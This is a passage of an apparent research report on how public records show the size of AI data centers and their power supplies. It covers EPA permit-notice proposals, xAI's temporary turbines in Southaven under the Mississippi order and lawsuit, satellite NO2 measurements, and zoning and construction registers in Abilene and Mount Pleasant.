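The former staff are most concerned about synthetic minor permits, and they want the public to be able to check whether the limits in them are strong enough. In 2021 the EPA's inspector general found that Oklahoma was issuing individual synthetic minor permits without the required public comment, and EPA staff said other states might be doing the same. The EPA also told the inspector general that it does little routine checking of minor permits but does look at those that attract comments or press coverage. Without public notice, fewer permits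 would get that attention. The proposal would also end the requirement to notify the EPA itself.

The workload argument is convincing when the source is a dry cleaner, but much less so when it is a site with 86 diesel generators. The former EPA staff suggest letting states skip notice in limited circumstances while keeping it for synthetic minors. That would spare agencies some work on small sources and still require notice for many of the largest generator fleets.

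The rule was still a proposal on October 6, 2026, according to *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026). The EPA had received more than 4,200 comments, and 14 state attorneys general had opposed the proposal. A final rule would not end notice everywhere at once, because a state that wants to drop an existing requirement from its federally approved air plan must hold a public hearing and get the EPA's approval.

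States that stop giving notice may also face more challenges later. The EPA says that if a minor permit never went through public comment, opponents may be able to contest it when the site needs a federal operating permit. Those challenges could make more records public, but probably after the developer has built much of the site.

### What Georgia's permits show

The proposal would probably change little for the Texas sites in Floodlight's survey, because Texas already approves permits by rule and standard permits without notifying the public about each site. The public would lose more in states that still announce such projects. In Georgia, regulators approved 20 minor permits for data centers' diesel generators between January 2025 and August 2026, compared with 17 in the previous 11 years. Jones (2026), in *Georgia Air Permits Draw Data Center Backlash*, takes these figures from an Axios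 report on state records. By these figures, the yearly rate rose about eightfold.

A nonprofit investigated the Covington project after a state notice, and its president told Rives that the EPA's proposal could make such notices harder to get. Keri Powell, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, warned that states could issue permits "in secret".

However, a state can stop announcing permits and still let people read the files. In the San Antonio case, the Environmental Integrity Project based its legal notice partly on documents from TCEQ's online records, including applications, emails from Vantage's consultant and an inspection report. According to the inspection report, VoltaGrid had built 20 gas engines at Omicron Drive by January 12, 2026, and ten of them were operational. In response to a public records request, TCEQ also confirmed that it had received no startup notice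 for the Rogers Road engines.

But researchers can use a permit file only if they know it exists. They can find it through a public notice, which typically gives the permit number, the facility's name and address, and a contact at the agency. Without notices, outsiders would have to check agencies' permit databases regularly, search for every company that might hold a permit, or wait until construction is visible.

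## What do the records miss when turbines are classed as temporary?

A developer may not need an air permit for temporary turbines, and without one, outsiders have no application, draft permit or public notice to find. Regulators apply looser rules to these movable gas turbines because each one is supposed to leave the site soon. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has used them to power two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The power plant for Colossus 2 is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026, its temporary turbines had a nameplate capacity of about 1.8 GW, none of it covered by an air permit.

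### Mobile, temporary or stationary?

The Clean Air Act regulates power plants and factories through permits, but it regulates cars, trucks and many movable engines through standards that manufacturers must meet. A turbine that counts as a mobile source therefore needs no construction permit. xAI argues that its turbines qualify because they sit on trailers and won't stay long. They are hardly portable in the everyday sense, though. Opponents say each one weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is 100 feet long, about the length of two semi-trailers, according to Greenberg Traurig.

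The EPA's definition of a stationary turbine seems to cover turbines classed as temporary. The NAACP quotes it in its *Complaint* (2026), filed against xAI in April of that year. A turbine is stationary if it neither propels itself nor is meant to move while operating, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". A turbine delivered by truck can therefore be stationary. The NAACP argues that any machine subject to these federal standards is legally a stationary source. If so, a state cannot exempt it by calling it mobile.

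Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, accepts that some movable engines are exempt. But he told DeSoto County News that they are usually much smaller, like a backup diesel engine or something a car could tow.

In January 2026 the EPA created a separate category for temporary turbines. The agency's fact sheet on the rule, *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), gives the maximum stay as 24 months. A turbine that stays longer loses its temporary status for the whole stay, including the first 24 months. The owner can't restart the 24-month limit by replacing the turbine with another temporary one.

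The EPA's category differs from Mississippi's exemption in several ways that affect the records:

| | Mississippi's mobile-source exemption | EPA's temporary category |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the turbine | Mobile source | Stationary source |
| Longest stay | 12 months | 24 months |
| Effect of replacing a turbine | Each turbine has its own 12 months | The original 24 months keep running |
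| NOx limit on natural gas | No fixed limit, but the state asked for available controls | 25 parts per million |
| Construction permit | Not required, according to the state | State permit rules can still apply |

The EPA's temporary category covers turbines that burn up to 850 million British thermal units of fuel an hour. At 35 percent efficiency, that is about 87 MW of electricity, nearly three times the output of the largest turbines in Southaven. The limit applies to each turbine and does not cap the size of the fleet.

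The rule also reduces the records that temporary turbines generate. Owners don't have to test them every year and have fewer monitoring and reporting duties. They must keep the manufacturer's emissions certification on site, along with the results of a recent test if the turbine is more than five years old, but outsiders are unlikely to see either document. The EPA argues that permitting could otherwise last longer than the need for the power. That is persuasive when a storm has knocked out a town's power plant, the kind of emergency the EPA describes, but less so when a data center plans to run on temporary turbines for a year or two.

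The EPA's rule treats trailer-mounted turbines as stationary for now but sets lighter requirements for temporary ones. Lawyers have described it in nearly opposite terms because they focus on different parts. Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) emphasizes the lighter requirements, while Earthjustice, the environmental law group that represents the NAACP, focuses on the need for a permit. In Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, the caption to a Floodlight thermal image describes turbines running in Southaven nearly two weeks after the EPA "ruled such turbines require permits".

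That could change, because the rule exempts portable turbines that the EPA regulates as nonroad engines, a category that includes many movable engines outside road vehicles. The EPA hadn't yet written nonroad standards for turbines when it issued the rule, but it sent a proposal to the White House for review in October 2026. If the EPA adopts the standards, turbines built to meet them could be entirely exempt from the stationary rules.

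EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), as published, gives the rule's starting date as January 15, 2026, but EPA's July correction gives March 16. The rule covers turbines whose construction began after December 13, 2024, so older machines in a rented fleet may fall under earlier standards.

### Memphis: a permit for 15 turbines

xAI began running turbines at Colossus 1 in the summer of 2024 but did not apply for a permit until January 2025. The application covered 15 turbines, but campaigners counted as many as 35 at the site, with a combined capacity of 421 MW.

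The Shelby County Health Department issued the permit for 15 Solar SMT-130 turbines on July 2, 2025. Mississippi's records list the same model at 16.48 MW, so the 15 would total about 247 MW. The permit therefore covered 43 percent of the turbines that campaigners had counted and 59 percent of the capacity.

The count included 20 more turbines than the permit. The counted turbines averaged 12 MW each, so at least some must have been smaller than the model in the permit. A researcher who used the permit to reconstruct the site's first year would have got the number of turbines, their average size and the start date wrong.

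The campaigners' 421 MW is an upper limit, because some of the turbines may have been spares, not yet connected, or due for removal.

The permit was probably the better guide to xAI's longer-term plans. It limits NOx to 2 parts per million and requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR), the ammonia-based system that Crusoe's turbines in Abilene also have. A company that expected to remove the turbines within months would have had little reason to accept those terms. The permit is in the name of CTC Property LLC, so a search for xAI might not find it.

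### Southaven before the list

On July 29, 2025, four weeks after the Memphis permit, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) wrote to xAI about the turbines planned for Southaven. It accepted that a turbine was a mobile source if it stayed on its trailer and was on the site for no more than 12 months. The first three turbines arrived on August 1. By the end of the month the site had 18, with a nameplate capacity of 405 MW.

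xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech was also seeking a permit for a permanent power plant at the same address. That took about seven months, and on March 11, 2026, the state approved 41 turbines totaling about 1.2 GW. This was a major permit, with strict emission limits and continuous NOx monitoring. It described the plant that MZX meant to build but not the 27 temporary turbines already on site. When members of the public raised those turbines in their comments, MDEQ replied that they needed no construction permit and were outside the review.

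An outsider who assumed that power would arrive only after the permanent permit would have dated the start of on-site generation at least seven months too late. The permit also did not show that the temporary fleet was about to grow much larger than the permanent plant.

The growth was hard to follow because no permit application accompanied it. When a developer files in stages, as Crusoe did in Abilene, each new application adds a document to the record. In Southaven, outsiders had to rely on figures from the lawsuit and the press. Earthjustice's statement *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* (May 2026) gave the plaintiffs' count of 33 turbines. The same month, Gizmodo reported a count of 46 from MDEQ, with details from agency emails obtained by the Southern Environmental Law Center. In June, Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI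 in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported 57, based on court filings.

An order that MDEQ and MZX signed in July gives an arrival date for every turbine, which makes it possible to check the earlier figures:

| Date in 2026 | Public figure at the time | Turbines on site, from the later order |
|---|---|---|
| March 11 | None in the permit for the permanent plant | 27 (576 MW) |
| April 14 | 27, with at least 495 MW, in the NAACP's complaint | 37 (876 MW) |
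| May | 33 from the plaintiffs and 46 from MDEQ | 43 (1,041 MW) when the month began and 58 (1,461 MW) when it ended |
| June | 57 in court filings | 58, then 60 from June 10 (1,506 MW) |
| July 15 | None until the order, two weeks later | 69 (1,776 MW) |

The complaint's count of turbines installed by December 2025 was almost exactly right, but xAI had added ten more by the time the NAACP filed it. The fleet then doubled again in three months. Even a regulator's count could therefore be badly out of date within weeks.

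The complaint's 495 MW is also lower than the 576 MW nameplate capacity listed in the order for the first 27 turbines. The plaintiffs may have used expected output instead, which the order puts at 505 MW for those turbines at the site.

### The July 2026 order

The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), dated July 30, settled how long the temporary turbines could stay. An agreed order is normally a way for a regulator and a company to resolve a compliance problem without going to court. This one attached what no permit had provided, a list of all 69 temporary turbines, with each one's model, pollution control, capacity, arrival date and retirement date:

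| Turbine model | Number | Nameplate capacity (MW) | Expected output at the site (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar SMT-130 | 14 | 231 | 182 |
| TM2500, several versions | 34 | 915 | 890 |
| Mitsubishi FT8 | 21 | 630 | 630 |
| Total | 69 | 1,776 | 1,702 |

This list is as good for estimating capacity as the equipment list in an ordinary permit. The order also gives the output that MZX expected at the site, while permits often give only nameplate capacity. Expected output and nameplate capacity differ by only 4 percent for the whole fleet, but MZX expected each SMT-130 to produce 13 MW, 21 percent below its nameplate rating. If the same is true a few miles away in Memphis, the 15 turbines in that permit would supply 195 MW, not their nameplate total of 247 MW.

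The expected output assumes air at 59°F. Gas turbines lose power in hotter air, so the fleet would produce less than the expected output on a summer afternoon, when a data center needs the most electricity for cooling.

The list's main weakness is that it appeared 363 days after the first turbines did, whereas an outsider who finds an ordinary permit application may learn about generators before they arrive. The list also has at least one error, since later records show that only 68 of the 69 listed turbines had been delivered. The missing turbine changes the total by at most 30 MW, or less than 2 percent.

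MDEQ had much of the information earlier. According to the order, MZX had sent it the turbines' types, power output and arrival dates "from time to time", most recently on June 12. An outsider who knew about the fleet could have asked for those messages, and the emails that campaigners obtained show that such a request could work. But without a permit file, it was harder to know that the messages existed.

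The order also created new records. MZX had to report every two weeks which turbines it had shut down. It also had to test the emissions of the 14 SMT-130s, the only turbines with SCR, and send MDEQ their temperature and pressure data. Any turbine that did not meet the order's conditions would immediately lose its mobile status and need an ordinary permit.

The retirement dates let an outsider forecast the fleet's capacity, which an ordinary permit rarely allows. Eleven of the turbines, totaling 290 MW, were due to stop by August 28, 2026. If MZX kept to that schedule, it had 58 turbines and 1,486 MW left. Another 16, including all those with SCR, were due to stop by the end of the year, leaving 42 turbines and 1,200 MW in January 2027. The last turbine was due to stop on July 14, 2027.

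Adding the temporary and permanent plants together gives about 3 GW but counts some load twice. The order describes the 41 permanent turbines as the future power source for MZX's computing facilities and the temporary ones as filling in until the permanent ones are ready, so at least part of the temporary fleet serves load that the permanent plant will take over. However, the temporary fleet's expected output is more than a third above the permanent plant's capacity, which could reflect spare turbines, a planned expansion or both.

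### The regulator's case and the court's answer

MDEQ relied on a provision in Mississippi's air rules that exempts mobile sources from the permits required for stationary sources. It said the state's federally approved air plan gave it discretion to apply this provision. As conditions, it required each turbine to remain portable and leave within a year, and xAI to use the pollution controls available for portable turbines. According to the order, xAI did so, and running the turbines without permits had not broken the state's rules.

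By July 2026, however, MZX wanted to keep some turbines longer because supply problems had delayed the permanent plant. MDEQ let 13 of the 14 SMT-130s stay beyond 12 months, until December 31. It reasoned that their SCR systems could meet the limits in the permanent plant's permit. The fourteenth needed no extension because it had arrived only in January.

The state's argument is strongest for those 14 turbines, which are about as clean as the permanent plant and are standing in for a permitted plant. It is weaker for the other 55, which have no SCR. Each of those might be removed within 12 months, but MDEQ counted each turbine's time separately, so the site could have temporary turbines for almost two years.

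State and federal officials also defended the fleet by citing the value of the computing it powers, which has little bearing on whether a turbine on a trailer is mobile. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, told the court that vital state and national interests were at stake. In June the US Justice Department, with support from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, asked to join the NAACP's case and have it dismissed.

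The court turned down the Justice Department on October 19, 2026, and on October 30 it ruled on xAI's own request to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Judge Debra M. Brown rejected the claim that the turbines are exempt as mobile sources. She wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. xAI had argued that it relied on MDEQ's letter. Brown agreed that the agency had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but said the court did not have to follow that view.

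The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide it. The NAACP wants the court to stop xAI from running unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose civil penalties. By its estimate, the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of NOx a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold for a major permit in the area. If the ruling stands, a company planning a similar fleet in Mississippi would have to apply for a major permit before building, and the application would give outsiders a full description of the equipment.

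Brown's reasoning could also matter in other states, because many of them use the same federal definitions. But that reasoning may not last. If the EPA adopts nonroad standards for turbines, companies could use federal rules to claim the mobile status that the judge rejected.

### Looking for the turbines from space

Someone who can't find a permit for turbines might still be able to detect their pollution. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two satellite instruments to measure nitrogen dioxide, one of the main gases in NOx, and test whether the Southaven turbines had changed the air around them.

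The researchers mainly used TEMPO, an instrument that measures pollution over North America every daylight hour. They first calculated how much more nitrogen dioxide there was within 5 kilometers of the turbines than in a reference area 10 to 20 kilometers away, which they weighted to resemble the land around the turbines in traffic, land use and earlier pollution. They then compared each early-afternoon scan in 2026 with scans from the same date and hour in 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the reference area removes region-wide changes, and matching the dates and hours removes the effects of season and time of day.

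From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by 1.10 quadrillion molecules per square centimeter relative to the reference area, or about 49 percent of the site's average over the two previous years. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.58 to 1.66 quadrillion, or roughly 26 to 74 percent of that average. The increase also appeared in all 300 repeat analyses, which used different combinations of seasons, reference areas and other settings.

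To check whether the change was unusual, they used the second instrument, TROPOMI, to compare Southaven with 655 other urban locations in the United States. Pollution at the typical location barely changed. Southaven's anomaly score, which accounts for how much pollution normally varies at each location, was 4.63, while no other location scored above 1.82. No location had scored above 2.68 in any year from 2020 to 2025. Nationwide weather or a change in satellite data processing is therefore very unlikely to have caused the increase.

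The turbines are also a better explanation than other local sources. The added pollution extended downwind of the site and built up when winds were weak, as expected if the site were the source. Two existing power plants nearby would together have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the same increase. The researchers found no such increase during construction at Southaven before the turbines arrived, or during construction of a large data center campus in Louisiana.

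Ground monitors would have been much less helpful, because the nearest recently active one for nitrogen dioxide is about 25 kilometers away, where the satellites detected no increase. Mississippi's draft ozone plan for the county also leaves the fleet out of its emissions inventory, although the plan runs to 2036. The study estimates that the fleet's pollution causes about four premature deaths a year, more than 80 percent of them outside Mississippi.

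### Why satellites can't replace an equipment list

The satellite data are strong evidence that a large new source of pollution existed, but they give only a rough estimate of its capacity. Qiang and colleagues found that each extra 100 MW of turbines without SCR was associated with a rise in satellite-measured pollution of 0.16 quadrillion molecules per square centimeter, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.26. Working backward from the April-to-July increase would give a capacity of about 420 to 2,200 MW. The researchers also needed documents that gave the fleet's capacity to establish this relationship.

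Pollution controls such as selective catalytic reduction (SCR) make turbines harder to detect by their NOx emissions. The researchers estimate that a change at this site would be detectable at about 100 kilograms of NOx an hour. At the average emission rate of the turbines without SCR, 0.46 kilograms per megawatt-hour, a fleet generating about 220 MW would reach that level. With SCR, the rate is about 0.04 kilograms per megawatt-hour, so the fleet would have to generate 2,500 MW. The permanent plant in Southaven could run at its full capacity of about 1,240 MW and emit only half the detectable amount.

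So the method suits the turbines that are most likely to lack permits, but it would miss even a very large plant with good controls. The method is also slow. Looking back over the data, the researchers found that the increase was detectable by May 2026, two months before the order listed the fleet but nine months after the first turbines arrived. Thermal images can show a single turbine running much sooner, as Floodlight's did in Southaven, but someone has to know where to point the camera.

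### Rebuilding the fleet from other records

Qiang and colleagues had to reconstruct when each turbine arrived and left to compare the pollution with the size of the fleet. They started with the July order and an amended version from September 11 that corrected some entries. They took the dates of shutdowns and removals from MZX's two-weekly reports. Where dates remained uncertain, they calculated lower and upper figures for capacity.

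Other evidence came from records outside the air agency. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which leases out the turbines, describes its contracts in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The pipeline company Texas Gas Transmission files with federal energy regulators a list of its customers and the capacity each has contracted. The capacity contracted for the Southaven site rose on May 7, 2026, when the turbine fleet was growing quickly. The pipeline company also posts the amount of gas scheduled for delivery each day.

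Gas records are especially useful because a turbine needs fuel whatever its legal status. An increase in contracted gas could point to an expansion that produced no permit application. On its own, contracted gas is a rough guide to megawatts, because a customer may reserve more than it uses and the electricity generated from it depends on the turbines' efficiency.

Operating records helped answer a question that the equipment list could not, which is how much of the fleet was in use. MZX's consultant had given MDEQ the running hours of 60 turbines for June 2026. From these, the researchers estimated that the fleet emitted an average of 216 kilograms of NOx an hour from April to July. They attribute 98 percent of this to turbines without SCR, which generated about 78 percent of the electricity. These figures make it possible to work back to the fleet's average output:

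216 kilograms an hour × 0.98 ÷ 0.46 kilograms per megawatt-hour = about 460 MW from turbines without SCR

460 MW ÷ 0.78 = about 590 MW from the whole fleet

Based on the arrival dates in the order, the site had an average of about 1.4 GW of turbines over those four months, so they produced a little over 40 percent of what they could have. Treating the 1,776 MW in the July order as the data center's power use would have overestimated its use in that period about threefold. The calculation is approximate because the researchers applied June's running patterns to the other months and had to assume each turbine's load. An average also does not show peak use, which matters more for estimating how many chips the data center can run.

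As a separate check, the researchers used scheduled gas deliveries and emission rates from turbine tests to estimate NOx emissions from mid-July to September. They estimated 181 to 309 kilograms an hour, a range that includes their estimate for the spring and early summer.

### When the turbines move on

xAI is only one customer for this kind of equipment. Solaris's contract for Colossus 2 has an initial term of seven years, while its two most recent contracts with other data centers run for ten, with options to extend. The company writes off the cost of its turbines over 25 years. A turbine that is temporary in Southaven may therefore have a long career at other sites, and the EPA's temporary category is available across the country.

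Older examples suggest that a temporary label poorly predicts how long a turbine will be used. In 2017 South Australia's government installed nine TM2500s, a model also used in Southaven, as an emergency power plant. By 2022 private operators had moved them to two other power stations under 25-year leases. In 2021 California approved two TM2500s for temporary use at a power plant. They stayed there, and in 2026 the state brought them under the plant's regular license, which requires SCR.

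These moves could lead to double counting. If xAI sends a turbine back and Solaris installs it at another data center, the same 30 MW could appear in the records of both sites. Arrival and retirement dates would help a researcher avoid counting it twice, but only if both sites published them. Serial numbers would help more, and Virginia requires Vantage to report them for its generators at VA2. Mississippi, however, lists the Southaven turbines only by the numbers 1 to 69.

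## What do zoning files, site plans and building permits add?

Even where turbines need no air permit, the data center usually needs local approval. Local governments in Virginia often decide alone whether a project goes ahead, according to Virginia Conservation Network. Local files describe the land and the buildings, which air permits mostly leave out, but seldom how much electricity the computers will use. In January 2026, Microsoft asked the village of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, to approve 15 more data centers but told reporters it had no estimate of their energy use available, KFIZ's *Microsoft wants to build 15 more data centers in Mount Pleasant* reports.

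### From rezoning to occupancy

Microsoft (2026) divides the development of a data center site into six steps: finding a site, buying land, planning and local permits, preparing the land, constructing the buildings, and operation. The names and order of the local records vary from place to place, but a large project typically leaves most of these:

| Record | What it may show | Date it fixes |
|---|---|---|
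| Rezoning or special permission | Site boundary, rough concept plan, limits on height or floor area | When the local government allows a data center on the land |
| Site plan | Number, size and height of buildings, generator yards, substations, phases | When officials approve the layout |
| Grading permit | Area to clear and level | Earliest lawful start of earthwork |
| Building permit | Floor area, construction cost, contractor | Earliest lawful start of the building |
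| Electrical permit | Size of the electrical service, transformers and switchboards | When the electrician may start, and later when the wiring passes inspection |
| Certificate of occupancy | Which building, or part of one, is fit for use | Earliest normal date of use |

The electrical permit comes closest to giving a figure for power. Large buildings use three-phase electricity, for which the calculation is:

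capacity = 1.73 × voltage × current

Suppose a permit lists 40 main switchboards, each rated at 480 volts and 4,000 amps. Each can carry about 3.3 MW, so together they can carry 133 MW. But many data centers supply their servers through two separate paths, either of which can carry the whole load. If this one does, the building can use no more than about 66 MW. An outsider needs the wiring diagram to tell whether it has two paths.

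Rezoning tends to produce the most records, because elected officials have to decide whether to allow a data center on the land. The developer has to make a case for the project, and neighbors can question it at a public hearing. If the zoning already allows data centers, officials only have to check the design against written standards, often without a hearing. The public record may then contain a site plan and some permits but no debate about the project's eventual size or its water or power supply.

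Microsoft's proposals in two Wisconsin villages show the difference. In Caledonia, it needed a rezoning. The concept plan that Microsoft (2025) showed neighbors that September marked out areas for development, low-density housing and a landfill. Wisconsin Public Radio (2025) reports that more than 40 residents spoke against the project during over two hours of comments before the plan commission voted. The developer had announced the site in July without naming the user, and Microsoft confirmed its role only the week before the meeting. Even a long file can therefore omit the user's name for months, and nondisclosure agreements with local officials can keep it secret longer.

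In Mount Pleasant, Microsoft was building on and around land once meant for a factory complex of the electronics maker Foxconn. The village board approved the 15 additional data centers unanimously and with little pushback, according to Wisconsin Public Radio (2026). The review still produced useful documents. The Daily Reporter (2026) describes a staff report with conditions on architecture, lighting, parking and water, and plans for three electrical substations.

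Most Texas counties have no power to zone land, so a site outside city limits there may have no zoning file. The Abilene campus is inside the city because its landowner, the energy company Lancium, had it annexed in 2021.

### Microsoft's plans in Mount Pleasant

Microsoft's first site plan shrank before the village approved it. In 2023, BizTimes reported that village documents showed plans for about 1.4 million square feet of data centers on 315 acres. The version that the board approved on September 25 of that year had three buildings totaling 1.11 million square feet, about a fifth less. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft gets approval for site plan at 1bn Mount Pleasant data center* reports that the two main buildings would be 61.5 and 26.5 feet tall. Heights help in estimating floor area from satellite images, because a two-story building can have twice the floor area of its roof.

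By 2024 Microsoft had 2.4 million square feet under construction and was planning another 2 million on 791 acres nearby, according to BizTimes' *Microsoft gets approval for third portion of Mount Pleasant data center campus*. The new portion would have two two-story data centers and four single-story ones. The Village of Mount Pleasant let Microsoft grade the land before approving the detailed plans, so an analyst who saw bare earth in a satellite image could not have assumed that the buildings had approval. The village plan commission's minutes give the site plan's file number, SP-24-17, and its address, 11508 Braun Road, and show that the engineering firm Dewberry applied on Microsoft's behalf.

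The January 2026 plans added 8.7 million square feet, according to Torres (2026) in *Microsoft's Mount Pleasant data centers to equal 40 Walmart Supercenters*. Adding all three figures gives 13.1 million square feet, but this probably counts some land twice. One of the January plans updated an earlier plan for a campus at Durand Avenue, with nine data centers and a taxable value of more than $7.97 billion, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Lockwood's online notes on the campus, *Mount Pleasant*, also place the 791 acres at Durand Avenue. The nine data centers therefore seem to replace the earlier six, which would reduce the total to 11.1 million square feet. A researcher can avoid this error by matching parcels and file numbers before adding areas.

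The 15 data centers were also at different stages. FOX6's *Mount Pleasant advances Microsoft expansion project with little opposition* reports that the board's approval would let Microsoft seek building permits at the larger site but only begin preparing the land at the smaller one. Microsoft had given the village no timeline for its next applications.

Local descriptions of progress need the same care. The 2.4 million square feet "under construction" in 2024 included a second phase. Microsoft paused work on that phase in January 2025, according to Epoch AI. A year later Microsoft was still finishing the first data center and planning to break ground on the second. The Village of Mount Pleasant's *Economic Development Activity* page puts private construction "completed in 2024" at nearly $1 billion, led by that first data center. The building wasn't finished, so the village must have been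 counting the value of work done during the year.

Completion dates for the first data center also differed. One Wisconsin Technology Council notice gave an expected completion date of 2026. A second gave August 2027, based on Microsoft's filings with the state's natural resources department. In June 2026, 14 months before the date in the state filing, Microsoft told residents that its first parcel was moving into operation. The later date may have covered the last of the work on the site, since an environmental agency needs to know how long the ground will be disturbed.

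### Abilene in the Texas construction register

Texas has a statewide register of construction projects because of a law on access for people with disabilities. An owner must register any project that costs $50,000 or more and submit the construction documents to a specialist for review, as the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Elimination of Architectural Barriers at a Glance* explains. Anyone can search the entries online. The register is useful as an early source because a local official may not accept a building permit application until the owner has registered the project, according to the law as quoted in a presentation from the Houston-Galveston Area Council (2022).

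Crusoe and its partners registered the Abilene buildings under the names "Project Ludicrous" and "Project Plaid". Many buildings have two entries, one for the shell, meaning the structure, walls and roof, and one for the fit-out, which turns the empty interior into data halls and offices. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) for building 1 is the earliest of these:

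| Entry | Registered | Listed start | Listed completion | Floor area (square feet) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 shell | July 22, 2024 | June 1, 2024 | May 30, 2025 | 482,000 | $292 million |
| Building 1 fit-out | September 4, 2024 | December 12, 2024 | September 15, 2025 | 484,960 | $140 million |
| Building 2 fit-out | December 16, 2024 | March 24, 2025 | December 24, 2025 | 484,960 | $384 million |
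| Building 3 shell | February 13, 2025 | March 21, 2025 | March 21, 2026 | 484,960 | $292 million |
| Building 3 fit-out | March 25, 2025 | March 21, 2025 | March 21, 2026 | 484,960 | $384 million |
| Building 7 shell | April 17, 2025 | June 9, 2025 | December 21, 2026 | 480,000 | $292 million |
| Building 7 fit-out | May 14, 2025 | June 2, 2025 | June 2, 2026 | 485,000 | $384 million |
| Building 8 fit-out | May 14, 2025 | June 23, 2025 | June 22, 2026 | 485,000 | $384 million |
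| Building 9 shell | December 17, 2025 | February 21, 2026 | April 15, 2027 | 738,382 | $6.3 billion |
| Building 10 shell | December 17, 2025 | March 11, 2026 | May 3, 2027 | 738,382 | $6.3 billion |
| Building 10 fit-out | December 17, 2025 | May 2, 2026 | November 11, 2027 | 738,382 | $6.3 billion |

The register showed that the campus was growing before the expansion was announced. In November 2024, the Texas Economic Development Corporation (2024) described a first phase of 998,000 square feet, or about two buildings, for an unnamed Fortune 100 tenant. The entry for building 3 appeared in the register on February 13, 2025. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), the city's economic development agency, announced 33 days later that an expansion to as many as eight buildings had been approved.

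However, an entry doesn't always come before construction. The owner registered the shell of building 1 seven weeks after its listed start date. The state charges a higher fee for late filing, so other owners presumably miss the deadline too.

Finding all the entries takes some work because the campus has at least three street addresses on two roads, and the listed owners include Lancium Abilene, Abilene DC 1, Crusoe Energy Systems and Abilene DC9. The tenant field doesn't identify who will use the computers. It gives the same individual's name for building 1, which serves OpenAI, and for building 10. Baxtel's *Lancium*, an entry in a commercial database, links buildings 9 and 10 to Microsoft.

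Someone who finds every entry can still count the floor area twice, because the shell and fit-out entries each list the whole building's area. If each of the first eight buildings has both entries, the total would be about 7.8 million square feet for a campus with 3.9 million.

The costs are harder to interpret. The department's *Architectural Barriers Fee Schedule* bases review fees on a construction cost that excludes land, furnishings and equipment that isn't part of the building's mechanical systems, so it would not include the servers. A $292 million shell and a $384 million fit-out come to $676 million a building, or about $5.4 billion for eight. But Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) puts the investment in the same eight buildings at $47 billion.

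Dividing $676 million by Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power gives 18 MW for a building that has 103 MW. Epoch AI attributes only $12 billion of that estimate to land, buildings and utility work. Dividing by $12 billion instead gives 56 MW, just over half the true figure.

The shells of buildings 9 and 10 each have an estimated cost more than 21 times that of an earlier shell, although they are only about one and a half times as large. Building 10's fit-out has the same $6.3 billion estimate as its shell, so the developer may have entered the cost of the whole building, perhaps including equipment, in both places. Researchers shouldn't add the two estimates unless another document shows that they cover separate costs.

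Smaller entries can also be useful. One covers a 126,425-square-foot campus core building. Another, from June 2026, covers two "power generation support buildings" at the same address as buildings 9 and 10, which is a good reason to look for a new turbine permit there.

### What tax agreements say about phases

Tax-abatement agreements, in which a local government waives some property tax to attract a project, can describe phases that have no building permits yet. Crusoe's agreement with Haskell County, Texas (2026) covers one or more data centers. It sets a minimum investment of $1 billion for the first phase, with construction expected to start by the end of 2028 and finish by the end of 2031. The company must supply a survey of the first phase's boundaries and notify the county when it starts vertical construction, which the agreement defines as pouring a foundation.

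An outsider can use these terms to work out what documents to look for, but the terms don't commit Crusoe to build anything. The company alone decides whether to build each phase and how large to make it, and it can cancel the agreement for any reason before December 31, 2030. The $1 billion is therefore a condition for the tax break and a poor basis for estimating the size of the finished site.

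### Can floor area be converted to power?

The first eight buildings in Abilene have about 4 million square feet and need about 1.2 GW, which is 300 watts per square foot. It would be convenient to apply this ratio to other site plans, since floor area is one of the easiest figures to find. Three other plans show how badly that can go:

| Project | Floor area (square feet) | Reported power (MW) | Watts per square foot | Estimate at 300 watts per square foot (MW) |
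|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, buildings 1 to 8 | 3.88 million | 1,176 | 303 | 1,164 |
| Abilene, buildings 9 and 10 | 1.48 million | 900 | 609 | 443 |
| Mount Pleasant, first site | 1.11 million | 450 | 405 | 333 |
| Lancium's 2021 plan for Abilene | 100,000 | Up to 200 | Up to 2,000 | 30 |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) gives the 900 MW figure for Microsoft's neighboring site. If buildings 9 and 10 account for all of it, they will use twice as much power per square foot as the same developer's eight buildings next door. Including the core building lowers this only to about 560 watts per square foot. Lockwood gives the 450 MW figure for Mount Pleasant but doesn't specify whether it includes cooling.

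The last row is an extreme case from the same land. The Texas Economic Development Corporation (2021) described Lancium's original plan as a campus for Bitcoin mining and other energy-intensive computing, with an initial 100,000 square feet of electrical equipment and servers. Lancium later built a 200 MW substation there. Dividing the substation's full capacity by that area gives 2,000 watts per square foot, which is an upper limit because the original plan might not have used all of that capacity.

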